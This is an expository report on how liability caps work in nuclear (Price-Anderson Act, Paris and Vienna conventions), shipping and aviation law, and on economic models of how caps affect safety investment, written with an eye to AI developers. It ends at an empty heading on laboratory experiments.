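# Liability caps and safety investment: evidence from nuclear power, shipping and aviation, and the options for AI

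## How nuclear, shipping and aviation law cap liability

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total damages that whoever is responsible must pay for one accident or one claim. If the cap is $100 million and an accident does $400 million of harm, the victims recover a quarter of their losses unless somebody else pays the rest. American shipowners have had such a limit since 1851 and American nuclear plants since 1957. A 1929 treaty set one for international airlines. In each case lawmakers wanted the industry to grow and feared that the risk of ruinous damages would hold it back. Critics reply that a firm has less reason to prevent its worst accidents if it will never pay their full cost. Legislators and scholars are now having the same argument about companies that build advanced AI.

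Lawmakers often pair a cap with strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the party was careless. A utility whose reactor contaminates a farm, for example, owes the farmer compensation even if it followed every rule. Nuclear laws add channelling, which places all liability for an accident on one party and frees its suppliers and partners. The farmer can then claim against the utility without having to find out which company sold it a bad valve. Both rules make a victim's case easier to win, and defenders of caps describe them as what an industry gives in return for its protection. Most of the caps below limit liability to third parties like the farmer, who is neither a customer nor an employee of the utility. The main exception is airline passengers, who are customers.

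A defendant can lose the protection of many liability caps through its own conduct, such as recklessness. This is called breaking the limit. For example, a shipowner who knowingly sends out a vessel with steering gear that does not work may be liable for the whole loss.

Bankruptcy can also limit what a firm pays, even where no statute caps its liability. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. For example, a company whose only asset is a $10 million ship cannot pay for a $300 million oil spill, whatever a court awards. This complicates any comparison between capped and uncapped industries, because victims of an uncapped firm may still collect no more than its assets are worth.

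### The two claims about caps, and Duke Power

The case against caps is that they create moral hazard: a party has less reason to take care when someone else bears the loss. Care here means whatever a party spends or gives up to make an accident less likely or less harmful. Anthony Heyes, an economist then at Royal Holloway College in London, applied the idea to nuclear power in the magazine Regulation (2002). He argued that a profit-maximizing operator will put more effort into preventing a catastrophe if it expects to pay more of the bill, and a cap reduces its share. He also admitted that there was almost no hard empirical evidence for this. A cap may also raise the activity level, which is how much of the dangerous activity firms carry on, however careful they are, because it makes each additional plant cheaper to own.

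The case for caps is that insurers, lenders and suppliers will stay away from a risk with no upper bound. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, in a story that the campaign site nuclear-news reposted as *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), that Japan's financing of new reactors in Tennessee and Alabama had stalled because its lenders feared being held liable for a meltdown. American officials had told them that they would carry no liability, but had not put the promise into legal form. American law already caps what anyone would owe for an accident at such plants, so the lenders seem to care at least as much about whom the protection covers as about how high the cap is.

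Vice President Dick Cheney had claimed that nobody would invest in nuclear plants unless Congress renewed their liability cap. Heyes accepted that this might be true but did not think it justified renewal. He argued that if nobody would undertake an activity without a subsidy, someone has to show that the activity is worthwhile and that the market has undervalued it. He thought the "infant industry" defence, that a new technology needs protection until it can compete on its own, had been coherent in the 1950s but had long since ceased to apply.

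Both claims reached the US Supreme Court in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Duke Power, a utility, was building the McGuire nuclear station in North Carolina and the Catawba station in South Carolina. Forty people who lived nearby, an environmental group and a labor union asked the courts to strike down the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law that then limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million.

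District Judge James McMillan heard four days of evidence in the autumn of 1976 and toured the McGuire plant, where the competence of Duke's engineers impressed him. He nonetheless ruled for the neighbours. *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), his opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter, contains the best-known judicial statement of the case against caps, that the Act "tends to encourage irresponsibility in matters of safety and environmental protection". McMillan conceded that utilities had other reasons to build carefully, because a core melt would devastate the finances of even the largest of them, but he thought a low cap on their liability to the public would still encourage them to take less care. He named no safety measure that Duke had skipped and compared Duke with no uncapped utility. The hearing had been about whether the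 neighbours could sue at all, and most of the evidence concerned how likely a meltdown was. His finding on safety should therefore be treated as an inference from incentives.

McMillan accepted the industry's claim that the plants would not be built without the Act. The neighbours needed this finding because they had to show that the Act caused the harm they complained of, while Duke had good reason to resist it. Much of the evidence came from congressional hearings. In 1956–57 Francis McCune of General Electric told legislators that, unless they acted by the end of the session, he saw no alternative to recommending a halt to work on the Dresden reactor. By 1975 the concern had reached smaller suppliers. Fred Rippy, whose small firm believed it was the only supplier of certain tiny reactor parts, wrote that it would probably stop bidding if the Act lapsed.

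Duke's position depended on its audience. In 1975 it wrote to Congress that extending the Act was necessary if nuclear power was to help meet the country's energy needs. In court a year later, its vice president, W. S. Lee, said that the company would try to go ahead without the Act, though he doubted that investors and the makers of bolts and wire would take part. Because the witnesses who predicted a halt in construction were asking for a law and Lee was defending a lawsuit, their statements are weak evidence of what firms would have done, even if the suppliers' fears were sincere.

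The Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the record supported a limit as a way to draw private companies into nuclear power. He wrote that the finding on safety "simply cannot withstand careful scrutiny", for two reasons. The cap did not change the rigor of the government's licensing review, and in an accident the utility itself would suffer perhaps the largest damages and face a real possibility of bankruptcy.

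Burger's two reasons, licensing and the utility's own losses, are both about what else keeps a plant safe, so they could be correct even if the cap reduced care somewhat. The licensing argument works to the extent that regulators can see and demand everything that matters, and Heyes was sceptical of regulators. He agreed that an operator's own losses would be enormous even with a cap, but argued that they would come nowhere near the $100 billion of harm that a worst-case accident could do. The disagreement is therefore over whether liability for the remaining tens of billions would change how an operator runs its plant. Neither court was given a measurement of that effect.

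Burger wrote that any cap Congress picked would be arbitrary because it had to rest on factors no one could measure. He considered the $560 million cap acceptable because an accident that exceeded it was so unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one happened.

### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act caps liability for an accident at a large American reactor at the sum of two layers of funding. The first layer is private insurance. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* requires the operator of a reactor of 100 megawatts or more to buy as much liability cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, currently sets that amount at $500 million (eCFR, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*). One policy covers all the reactors at a site. American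 Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an insurance pool, writes all of these policies. In 2025 the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. ANI's *Insurance* page describes the $500 million as a lifetime total for the site, so a payout on one accident leaves less for the next.

Retrospective premiums fund the upper layer. If an accident at one reactor causes more than $500 million in damage, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes a premium. The NRC sets the maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any one year. The pool has 95 reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the two layers together at $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge that owners owe if claims and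 legal costs exceed the first amount. This total is the cap on liability. The annual limit means the pool can provide at most about $2.3 billion a year, so full payment would take more than six years, though the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money.

How the premiums are divided matters for any argument about care, because the owner of the reactor that fails pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as owners with perfect safety records. The industry as a whole is liable for up to $16.3 billion, but the firm at fault contributes at most about $166 million for each reactor it owns, including a surcharge. Adding reactors to the pool would raise the industry's cap without changing that firm's maximum contribution. The firm's heavier losses are on its own site, from damage to the plant and from the cleanup, for which the NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate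 property insurance.

The statute's cap applies even when an operator's conduct is reckless or deliberate. The statute also bars punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, wherever the federal government would have to pay under an indemnity agreement. In exchange, after a severe radioactive release, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault, which amounts to strict liability. McMillan thought this was a poor bargain for the public, because state courts would probably have held a reactor owner strictly liable anyway. American law channels liability to the operator only indirectly, because a victim may sue a supplier, but the operator's cover and the cap extend to the supplier as well.

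The Act comes close to providing a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what liable parties and insurers cover. If an accident's losses exceed the cap, Congress has undertaken to review the accident and do whatever it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation", but it has not named a source of funds. The Act leaves Congress free to raise the money through a tax on reactor owners, so the industry could owe more after an accident. The federal share used to be more definite. When the Supreme Court decided *Duke Power*, the $560 million cap consisted of $140 million of private insurance, $315 million from reactor owners and $105 million from the government. As private insurance and owners' contributions grew past $560 million, the government's fixed share for large reactors fell to zero.

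Small reactors follow a different rule, one of the few anywhere that bases an amount on estimated danger. For a reactor under 100 megawatts of electrical capacity, the NRC calculates the required insurance by multiplying $185 by the licensed power in thermal kilowatts and by a population factor between 1 and 2. To find the factor, officials draw a circle around the plant whose radius in miles is the square root of its thermal megawatts. They divide the population of each district within the circle by the square of its distance from the reactor, then add the results. A reactor of 250 thermal megawatts in empty country, with a factor of 1, would need about $46.3 million of insurance. Near a city, a factor of 2 would give $92.5 million, but the rule limits the requirement to $74 million. The formula sets only the compulsory insurance. Total liability is capped at $560 million for any such reactor,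 and the federal government pays for damage above the insured amount up to that cap.

Liability for contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites is capped at $16.6 billion, and the department pays all of it. The department retains some influence over their conduct through fines for safety violations, and employees who knowingly break the rules can be prosecuted.

Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years. The most recent extension, in March 2024, added 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors licensed before the Act expires keep their protection for as long as they operate.

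Elsewhere, two families of treaties shape nuclear liability law. *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a summary by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says both make the operator alone legally liable, regardless of fault. The Paris Convention of 1960, which covers most of Western Europe, originally capped the operator's liability at 15 million special drawing rights (SDRs, an International Monetary Fund unit of account, each worth about $1.40 in April 2026). A revision in force since January 2022 sets the operator's share at €700 million, with €500 million more from the state where the plant stands and €300 million from member states jointly. It also dropped the requirement that states cap operators' liability, so countries that prefer unlimited liability can now join. The Vienna Convention of 1963 has members from Argentina to Ukraine. Its 1997 revision bars states from setting the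 operator's limit below 300 million SDRs, roughly $420 million, but only 17 countries had joined the revised version by April 2026. The United States belongs to neither family. It is party to a separate convention under which member states contribute to one another's accident compensation, which would add about $57 million for an accident on American soil.

### Shipping

The US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 caps a shipowner's liability at the value of the vessel plus its "pending freight", the money the voyage was earning (U.S. Code, *General limit of liability*). In *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)*, the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer owned by the shipowners it insures, explains how owners use this cap. An owner goes to court, sets up a fund equal to the ship's value after the collision plus the freight, and obtains an order that forces every claimant to apply to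 that fund.

Valuing the ship after the accident means, oddly, that the owner's liability cap falls as the damage to the ship increases. If a cargo ship worth $60 million sinks with $2 million of freight due, the cap for property damage is $2 million. If the ship instead reaches port with $10 million of damage, the cap is $52 million.

Congress softened this limit for deaths and injuries. Owners of most seagoing ships must make at least $420 per ton available for those claims, which comes to $21 million for the 50,000-ton ship. The rule does not cover tankers, tugs, barges, fishing boats or pleasure yachts. The $420 figure dates from 1984, and inflation has since cut its real value by more than half.

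The American cap is comparatively easy to lose. It applies only if the owner proves that the loss happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge", which roughly means personal involvement in what went wrong or awareness of it. For death and injury claims on seagoing ships, the law treats the owner as knowing whatever the captain or the company's superintendent knew before the voyage began.

Many other maritime countries apply the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims of 1976, with the higher limits of a 1996 protocol that governments raised again in 2015. Its index, the quantity that sets the size of a cap, is gross tonnage. The formula works in bands, like income tax. For property claims an owner answers for 1.51 million SDRs on the first 2,000 tons, then 604 SDRs for each ton up to 30,000, 453 for each ton up to 70,000, and 302 for each ton beyond. The 50,000-ton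 ship therefore has a property limit of

1,510,000 + (28,000 × 604) + (20,000 × 453) = 27,482,000 SDRs,

or about $38 million. A separate fund for death and injury uses rates exactly twice as high and comes to 54,964,000 SDRs, about $77 million. If that fund runs short, the unpaid injury claims share in the property fund.

This limit is the same whether or not the ship sinks, whether the ship is new or ready for scrap, and whether it carries grain or explosives. Tonnage is easy to verify and hard to manipulate, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a ship is. Governments have agreed separate treaties for oil tankers, where the mismatch is most obvious.

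In 1976, negotiators raised the limits on shipowners' liability in exchange for making those limits very hard to break. To exceed a limit, a claimant must prove that the loss came from the owner's personal act, done with intent to cause it or "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". A captain's recklessness is not enough, and if the owner is a company, the fault must lie with senior management.

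The United States has its own liability rules for oil spills. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, makes a ship's owner or operator strictly liable for cleanup and damage, up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage. After an adjustment in 2023, the limit for a large double-hulled tanker was $2,500 per gross ton or about $21.5 million, whichever was greater. The rate was $4,000 per ton for a single-hulled tanker and $1,300 for ships other than tankers. A 50,000-ton tanker therefore had a cap of $125 million with a double hull and $200 million with a single hull. This difference rewarded owners for a specific safety measure, since adding the second hull reduced what they could owe after a bad spill by up to $75 million. Offshore drilling platforms have no limit on liability for cleanup costs, but their limit for other damage was about $168 million.

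Shipowners lose these caps much more easily than the tonnage convention's. An owner loses the cap if the spill resulted from gross negligence or from a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation, even if an employee or contractor committed the violation. An owner who fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the cleanup also loses the cap. Above the cap, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, funded largely by a tax on each barrel of oil, pays cleanup costs and claims up to its own limit. States may impose further liability with no limit.

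### Aviation

The Warsaw Convention capped airlines' liability in 1929, when commercial flying was barely a decade old. It limited what an airline owed for the death or injury of a passenger on an international flight to 125,000 gold francs, about $8,300 at the postwar price of gold. In exchange, the convention presumed the airline to be at fault unless it proved that it had taken all necessary measures. A passenger who proved wilful misconduct could recover more than the limit. Half a century later, defenders of the Price-Anderson Act cited this bargain to McMillan as a precedent for the one in the Act.

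The Montreal Convention of 1999 has replaced the Warsaw Convention on most international routes. Unlike Warsaw, it caps only liability without fault. The airline is strictly liable for each passenger's losses up to a fixed sum, which has been 151,880 SDRs (about $213,000) since December 2024. It is also liable for all losses above that sum unless it proves that neither it nor its staff were negligent, or that someone else's wrongdoing alone caused the harm. A family with larger losses therefore does not have to prove negligence to recover them.

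The rules for third parties, meaning people on the ground, are less uniform. The Rome Convention of 1952 made an aircraft's operator strictly liable for damage on the surface, up to a limit set by the aircraft's maximum take-off weight. For a jet of 78 tonnes, the size of a common single-aisle airliner, the limit was 13.3 million gold francs, about $880,000 at the same postwar price of gold. The limit could be exceeded only if the damage was intended. The United States and Britain never joined the convention, and neither caps such claims.

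Later rules have kept weight as the index. A 2009 convention proposed ten weight classes, with caps from 750,000 SDRs for an aircraft of up to 500 kilograms to 700 million SDRs for one above 500 tonnes. The caps again applied only to strict liability, with liability for negligence above them. The convention has not come into force, but Germany's Air Traffic Act applies the same scale to strict liability for ground damage. The European Union uses the scale to set the insurance that every aircraft operator must carry, which is 300 million SDRs (about $420 million) for the 78-tonne jet. A heavier aircraft carries more fuel and hits harder, so weight is a better guide to harm on the ground than tonnage is to harm at sea. But the scale does not account for what lies beneath the flight path, whereas the NRC tries to account for a small reactor's surroundings with its population factor.

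### The rules side by side

| Regime | Who is protected | Index | What breaks the limit | Who pays above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, large reactors | Operator, suppliers and anyone else liable | Available insurance plus a fixed sum for each reactor in the pool | Nothing | Congress has promised to act, and may tax reactor owners |
| Paris and Vienna conventions | Operator; suppliers owe nothing | Fixed sum per accident, which each state sets above a treaty minimum | Nothing | The state and, under some treaties, other member states, up to set sums |
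| US Limitation Act of 1851 | Shipowner | Value of the ship after the accident plus freight | Owner's privity or knowledge | Nobody |
| Limitation convention of 1976/1996 | Owner, charterer, manager, operator, salvor | Gross tonnage | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge of the probable loss | Nobody |
| Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | Owner or operator of the ship or platform | Gross tonnage and hull type; fixed sum for platforms | Gross negligence, breach of a federal safety rule, failure to report or help | Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, up to its own ceiling |
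| Montreal Convention | Airline | Fixed sum per passenger, for strict liability only | Airline's failure to disprove negligence | The airline |
| Rome Convention of 1952 | Aircraft operator | Maximum take-off weight | Intent to cause damage | Nobody |

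## What economic models predict about caps and care

Economists usually treat a liability cap as a version of the judgment-proof problem. After a $50 billion accident, a firm whose liability is capped at $10 billion pays the same as a firm with only $10 billion in assets, so the same model covers both. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how a shortage of assets affects care and the demand for insurance. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest 2003) extends the analysis to other kinds of care and includes statutory caps among the limits it covers.

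### The basic model

A strictly liable firm spends x dollars a year on care. The yearly chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction. An accident does harm H to third parties. The law caps the firm's liability at K, and the firm has assets of A. If it simply wants the lowest expected cost, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(H, K, A),

where "min" stands for the smallest of the three amounts. The cost to society is x + p(x) × H. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar of care saves it one dollar in expected payments, so if it would pay less than H after an accident, it stops too early.

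A liability cap affects how careful a firm is only when the cap is lower than both the harm an accident could do and the amount the firm could pay. A $15 billion cap makes no difference to a firm whose worst accident would do $2 billion of harm. Repealing that cap also would not make an uninsured firm with $10 billion in assets more careful, because the firm could not pay $15 billion anyway.

Suppose a plant has a 0.2% chance each year of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm. For $40 million a year, its owner could halve the chance to 0.1%. This would cut expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million, a benefit $10 million greater than the cost. But the owner has no insurance and only $10 billion to lose, so the measure would reduce its own expected losses by only $10 million a year, and it decides not to spend the $40 million.

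Legislators might respond by capping liability at $15 billion and making the owner insure the whole amount. If the insurer charges the expected loss and can see whether the owner has taken the measure, taking it cuts the premium from $30 million to $15 million. That is a stronger incentive than the uninsured owner had, but still too weak. If the insurer charges a flat premium, the owner saves nothing by taking the measure, so compulsory insurance has weakened the incentive.

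| Arrangement | Available to pay victims | Owner's yearly gain from the measure | Does it pay $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $10 billion | $10 million | No |
| $5 billion cap, no insurance | $5 billion | $5 million | No |
| $15 billion cap, no insurance | $10 billion | $10 million | No |
| $15 billion cap, fully insured, risk-based premium | $15 billion | $15 million | No |
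| $15 billion cap, fully insured, flat premium | $15 billion | Nothing | No |
| $40 billion cap, fully insured, risk-based premium | $40 billion | $40 million | Just breaks even |
| No cap, fully insured, risk-based premium | $50 billion | $50 million | Yes |

Even a low cap leaves some incentive to invest in safety. With a $15 billion cap and risk-based premiums, the owner would still pay for any measure that made the accident less likely and averted more than $3.33 of expected harm per dollar spent, but would reject those that averted between $1 and $3.33. How much the cap reduces safety depends on how many measures fall in that range, which can't be determined from theory alone.

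Real accidents also vary in size. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), accounted for this by averaging the smaller of the damage and the cap over every possible accident. A cap weakens the operator's incentive to prevent catastrophes, but not small accidents, which the operator still pays for in full.

The model can also include Chief Justice Burger's point in *Duke Power* that a utility would suffer heavy losses of its own. Suppose the plant accounts for $6 billion of the owner's $10 billion in assets, and the accident destroys it. Victims can then collect at most $4 billion, and the owner loses $10 billion in all. Any cap above $4 billion does not affect the owner's decision, much as Burger thought. However, the owner still takes too little care, refusing the $40 million measure because it cannot lose more than it has.

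Because the Price-Anderson Act spreads the cost of an accident across the industry, liability gives any one operator only a very weak incentive to prevent one. If an owner has a single reactor, its insurance policy and retrospective premiums would provide at most about $666 million in compensation. Even if the insurer priced the policy to match the risk exactly, halving a 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe would save the owner less than $700,000 a year in liability costs.

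### What compulsory insurance adds

The owner in the example would not choose to buy insurance. Full cover for $50 billion would cost $100 million a year, and $80 million of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell showed that a firm indifferent to risk never buys cover if its assets are less than the harm it could do. A firm that dislikes risk buys cover only if its assets exceed a certain level.

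Compulsory insurance can raise or lower care, depending on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's 1986 model, a fully insured firm takes the efficient amount of care if its premium depends on that care, and none if it does not. He gave the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The insurer can check fairly easily whether the utility has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators. The utility might therefore economise on training, although it would have trained them properly if its own $200 million were at risk. Shavell noted that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would reduce care.

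A flat premium greatly weakens a firm's incentive to reduce risk when insurance replaces the firm's own stake, but hardly weakens it when insurance is added to that stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied the more usual legal rule, under which a firm's assets and insurance together must reach a set amount. Under this rule, the owner in the example would buy only $5 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion. After paying a flat premium of $10 million a year, it would still have $9.99 billion to lose, so halving the accident risk would be worth $9.99 million to it.

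The missing $10,000 comes from a second form of moral hazard: paying the premium leaves a firm with less to lose. In an example Shavell constructed, someone with assets of 50 could do harm of 100, and spending 2.49 on care would cut the probability from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, taking care reduces their expected loss by 2.50, so they take it. A requirement to insure up to about 87 costs them at least 3.66 in premiums, which lowers the saving from care to about 2.32, so they stop taking it. The result depends on a high accident risk and a very narrow margin between the saving from care and its cost. For rare catastrophes, the premium is tiny compared with the firm's assets.

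Insurers can do more than set prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) listed other tools, including deductibles, inspections, safety research and refusing to insure a careless firm. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argued that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard the cover creates. In the example, an insurer would get the measure adopted without a discount by making it a condition of a flat-rate policy.

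Shavell pointed out that customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has a reason to take care even if it could never pay damages. Passengers can avoid an airline with a bad record, but a farmer downwind of a reactor has no comparable way to punish its owner. The model therefore predicts that a cap on claims by third parties will reduce care more than an equally tight cap on claims by well-informed customers.

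### Negligence and caps that a firm can lose

Limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose a court would consider an owner negligent for not taking the $40 million measure. An owner that takes it spends $40 million and owes nothing after an accident, while one that skips it faces a 0.2% chance of paying up to the cap. The measure is then worth buying if the cap is at least $20 billion and the owner could pay that much. This is half the cap needed under strict liability. Shavell's explanation is that due care removes liability entirely under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely.

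The same reasoning applies to caps that a firm can lose through its own conduct. For example, a strictly liable owner might have $30 billion available to pay claims and a $15 billion cap that it loses if it skips the measure. Taking the measure costs $40 million and leaves a 0.1% chance of paying $15 billion, for an expected total of $55 million. Skipping it leaves a 0.2% chance of paying $30 billion, an expected cost of $60 million, so the owner takes the measure. With no cap, the owner would skip the measure, because taking it would have an expected cost of $70 million and skipping it $60 million.

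A breakable cap can thus produce more care than unlimited liability, because a careful firm keeps the cap and owes less after an accident. This works only if the firm has enough money to lose when the cap is lifted, which in this example means more than $27.5 billion. Courts must also treat the omission as a reason to lift the cap. The Oil Pollution Act, which lifts the cap for a breach of a federal safety rule, meets this second condition better than the 1976 shipping convention, which requires intent or knowing recklessness.

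### When limited assets lead to too much care

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a firm that might go bankrupt may take too much care rather than too little. Shavell's 1986 model assumed that spending on care does not reduce the money victims could collect. If it does, victims bear part of the cost of care. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) restated the result simply. A dollar spent on care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the chance that it would have lost that dollar anyway.

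For example, suppose a contractor with $10 million faces a 70% chance of an accident that would do $11 million of harm. A $3 million safety measure would cut the chance to 45%, averting $2.75 million of expected harm, which is less than the measure costs. But the contractor would buy it anyway. Without the measure, it expects to lose $7 million, which is 70% of its $10 million. With the measure, it has only $7 million left for victims to take, so its expected cost is $3 million plus 45% of $7 million, or $6.15 million.

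This effect is negligible for rare catastrophes. If the uninsured plant owner spent $40 million on care, it would have $40 million less to hand over in an accident, but at a 0.1% chance of an accident, the implied discount is only $40,000 a year. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) notes that the discount also disappears when the binding limit is a statutory cap, because spending on care does not reduce what a solvent firm owes under the cap. Beard's result is therefore a poor defence of caps on nuclear or AI liability, though it may matter for small firms with frequent accidents.

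### Preventing accidents and containing them

The basic model assumes that care makes accidents less likely, but some care makes them less severe instead. A ship's navigation equipment helps it avoid a wreck, while its lifeboats save people after one. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that as the limit on liability falls, a firm gradually spends less on making accidents less likely. Its spending on making them less severe stays at the efficient level until the limit reaches a threshold, then drops to zero.

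Suppose a plant has a 0.2% chance of an accident each year. For $10 million a year, its owner could install a containment system that would cut the harm from an accident from $50 billion to $20 billion, without making one less likely. The system would reduce expected harm by $60 million a year, six times its cost. But under a $15 billion cap, the owner would owe $15 billion with or without containment, so it would gain nothing by installing the system. Risk-based premiums would not help, because the insurer's expected payout would be the same either way. The system becomes worth buying only when the cap reaches $25 billion. In general, the cap must reach the harm that remains after efficient care, plus the cost of that care divided by the probability of an accident: $20 billion + $10 million / 0.002 = $25 billion.

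Heyes and Liston-Heyes pointed out that once damage from an ongoing accident passes the cap, the operator owes nothing extra if the damage grows, so liability gives it no further reason to stop the escalation. Under proportional liability, a firm would pay a fixed share of the harm, however large. If that share were 30%, the firm would gain $18 million a year from the same containment system and would buy it.

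A cap can even make a firm overspend on prevention because the firm neglects containment. Suppose the cap is $22 billion and the owner can now halve the chance of an accident for $21 million. Containment would reduce the owner's expected liability by only $4 million, so the owner declines it. Halving the chance would reduce it by $22 million, so the owner buys that. Care and expected harm then cost society $71 million a year, compared with $50 million under containment alone. The firm spends more than twice the efficient amount on safety, so an observer who looked only at its safety budget might conclude that the cap was harmless.

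### Too many plants

A cap also affects how many plants firms build. With the original $40 million measure in place and no containment system, the example plant costs society $90 million a year in care and expected harm. If it earns $60 million a year before those costs, it should close. But the uninsured owner expects to pay only $20 million and keeps it running, as does an owner with a $15 billion cap and a $30 million premium. A $40 billion cap is just high enough to make the owner buy the measure, but it brings the owner's costs to only $80 million, so a plant earning $85 million would stay open when it should close.

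Insurance with a flat premium gives the owner no reason to operate safely, but it still improves the decision whether to have a plant at all, because the premium is a cost of having one. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) likewise treats the scale of operation as a separate choice from care, and one that firms with too little wealth to cover their liabilities are likely to get wrong.

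In *The economics of nuclear accident law*, Trebilcock and Winter (1997) applied this reasoning to reactors and concluded that operators should face unlimited strict liability. According to Binder's (2011) account of their argument in *Managing Risk and Dealing with Uncertainty*, strict liability makes the operator count the whole harm when it chooses its level of care. The price of electricity then includes the cost of accidents, so customers buy less if the risk is high. Under a negligence rule, the price would leave out that cost whenever the operator had met the legal standard.

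Trebilcock and Winter also answered the objection that nuclear power customers are often potential victims of an accident, and so could bargain with the operator for more safety. They argued that a customer deciding how much power to buy may consider the danger to herself but will ignore the danger to everyone else.

Their conclusion requires operators that can pay for the harm or buy insurance in a competitive market. Without either, removing a $15 billion cap would change nothing for the owner with $10 billion. *Economic models of compensation for damage caused by nuclear accidents* argues that capped liability combined with insurance from national pools leaves operators bearing too little of the risk. This combination is a more practical target than the cap alone, because someone has to fund the extra liability under a higher cap.

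### Regulation as a substitute

A regulator that knows about the $40 million measure can require it. The cap then has no effect on that decision, which is why the Supreme Court gave such weight to reactor licensing. Shavell identified two limits to this solution. The regulator must know enough to write good rules, and a firm that obeys them still does not pay for the risk that remains. In the example, a compliant owner with $10 billion and no insurance would spend $40 million on care and expect to pay $10 million in damages, while the public bore another $40 million of expected harm. Each plant would take the right level of care, but too many plants would operate because their owners would not bear the full expected harm.

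Regulators may also leave some safety decisions to operators. In the 1990s the City of Toronto and others unsuccessfully challenged Canada's cap on nuclear liability in court. Ralph Winter, who had written a report on the cap with Trebilcock, testified about an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro. In the transcript Heyes excerpted in *Regulation*, Winter thought the memo supported the assumption that the utility "has discretion in safety decisions even under regulation". He added that the utility knew what extra safety cost and looked for alternatives to paying for it. This is some evidence that liability could have influenced the utility's decisions, though one memo cannot show that a higher cap would have changed any of them.

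### A cap as a remedy for another distortion

In an otherwise perfect market, the best policy is to make firms pay for all the harm they cause. Real markets have other distortions, and the theory of the second best holds that correcting one can make things worse if it was offsetting another. Writing in *Regulation*, Heyes argued that anyone who defends the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap must therefore name the distortion it offsets. He also warned that the cap and another distortion can push in the same direction, which would strengthen the argument for removing the cap.

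Pollution from rival fuels is one possible justification for capping nuclear liability. If coal plants do not pay for their pollution, making nuclear power artificially cheap could bring the mix of fuels closer to what it should be. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cited a 1992 estimate that existing coal plants in Ontario, even with scrubbers, imposed costs of 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour on other people. Their own estimates of the expected damage from nuclear accidents were typically below one cent.

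But this is an argument for more nuclear power, and a cap promotes it while reducing care. Under the insured $15 billion cap with risk-based premiums, the owner skips the $40 million measure and pays $30 million a year in premiums, while the public bears $70 million of expected harm. If the government instead required full cover for $50 billion and paid the owner $60 million a year, the owner would buy the measure, pay a $50 million premium, and have the same net cost of $30 million. The public would pay $60 million instead of bearing $70 million. A cash subsidy is therefore better if the owner can buy $50 billion of cover. Defenders of caps can reply that nobody sells that much, and the dispute is then about how much cover insurers will actually provide.

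Other distortions make a cap harder to defend. Trout lists several that can reduce care even when liability is unlimited. Competitors may use a firm's safety research for free, a firm thatounts on a government rescue may expect to lose less in a catastrophe, and an overconfident founder may underestimate the risk. A cap would add to each of these problems. Risk aversion can have the opposite effect. Shavell found that a risk-averse firm with enough assets to pay for the harm may spend more on care than is efficient. A cap could correct that excess, but it would remove the right amount only by coincidence.

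### What the models need from elsewhere

The models predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. If the measure in the example cost $8 million instead of $40 million, even the uninsured owner would buy it. At $12 million, the owner would not buy it if uninsured, but would with a $15 billion cap and risk-based insurance. The prediction depends on what safety measures cost, how well they work and what insurers can observe. It also assumes that managers respond to small changes in the probability of enormous losses, an assumption that researchers have begun to test with human subjects.

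Engineers' estimates of accident risk do not show how a liability cap affects safety. In the Canadian case, a lawyer suggested to Winter that anyone estimating the probability of an accident would already have taken the relevant factors into account. Winter replied that he assumed such estimates were based on "the current standards of care and regulation". They give the probability of an accident at operators' current level of care, which the cap may already have influenced. Measuring the cap's effect would also require the probability at the level of care operators would take without it.

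## Laboratory experiments on liability and safety spending

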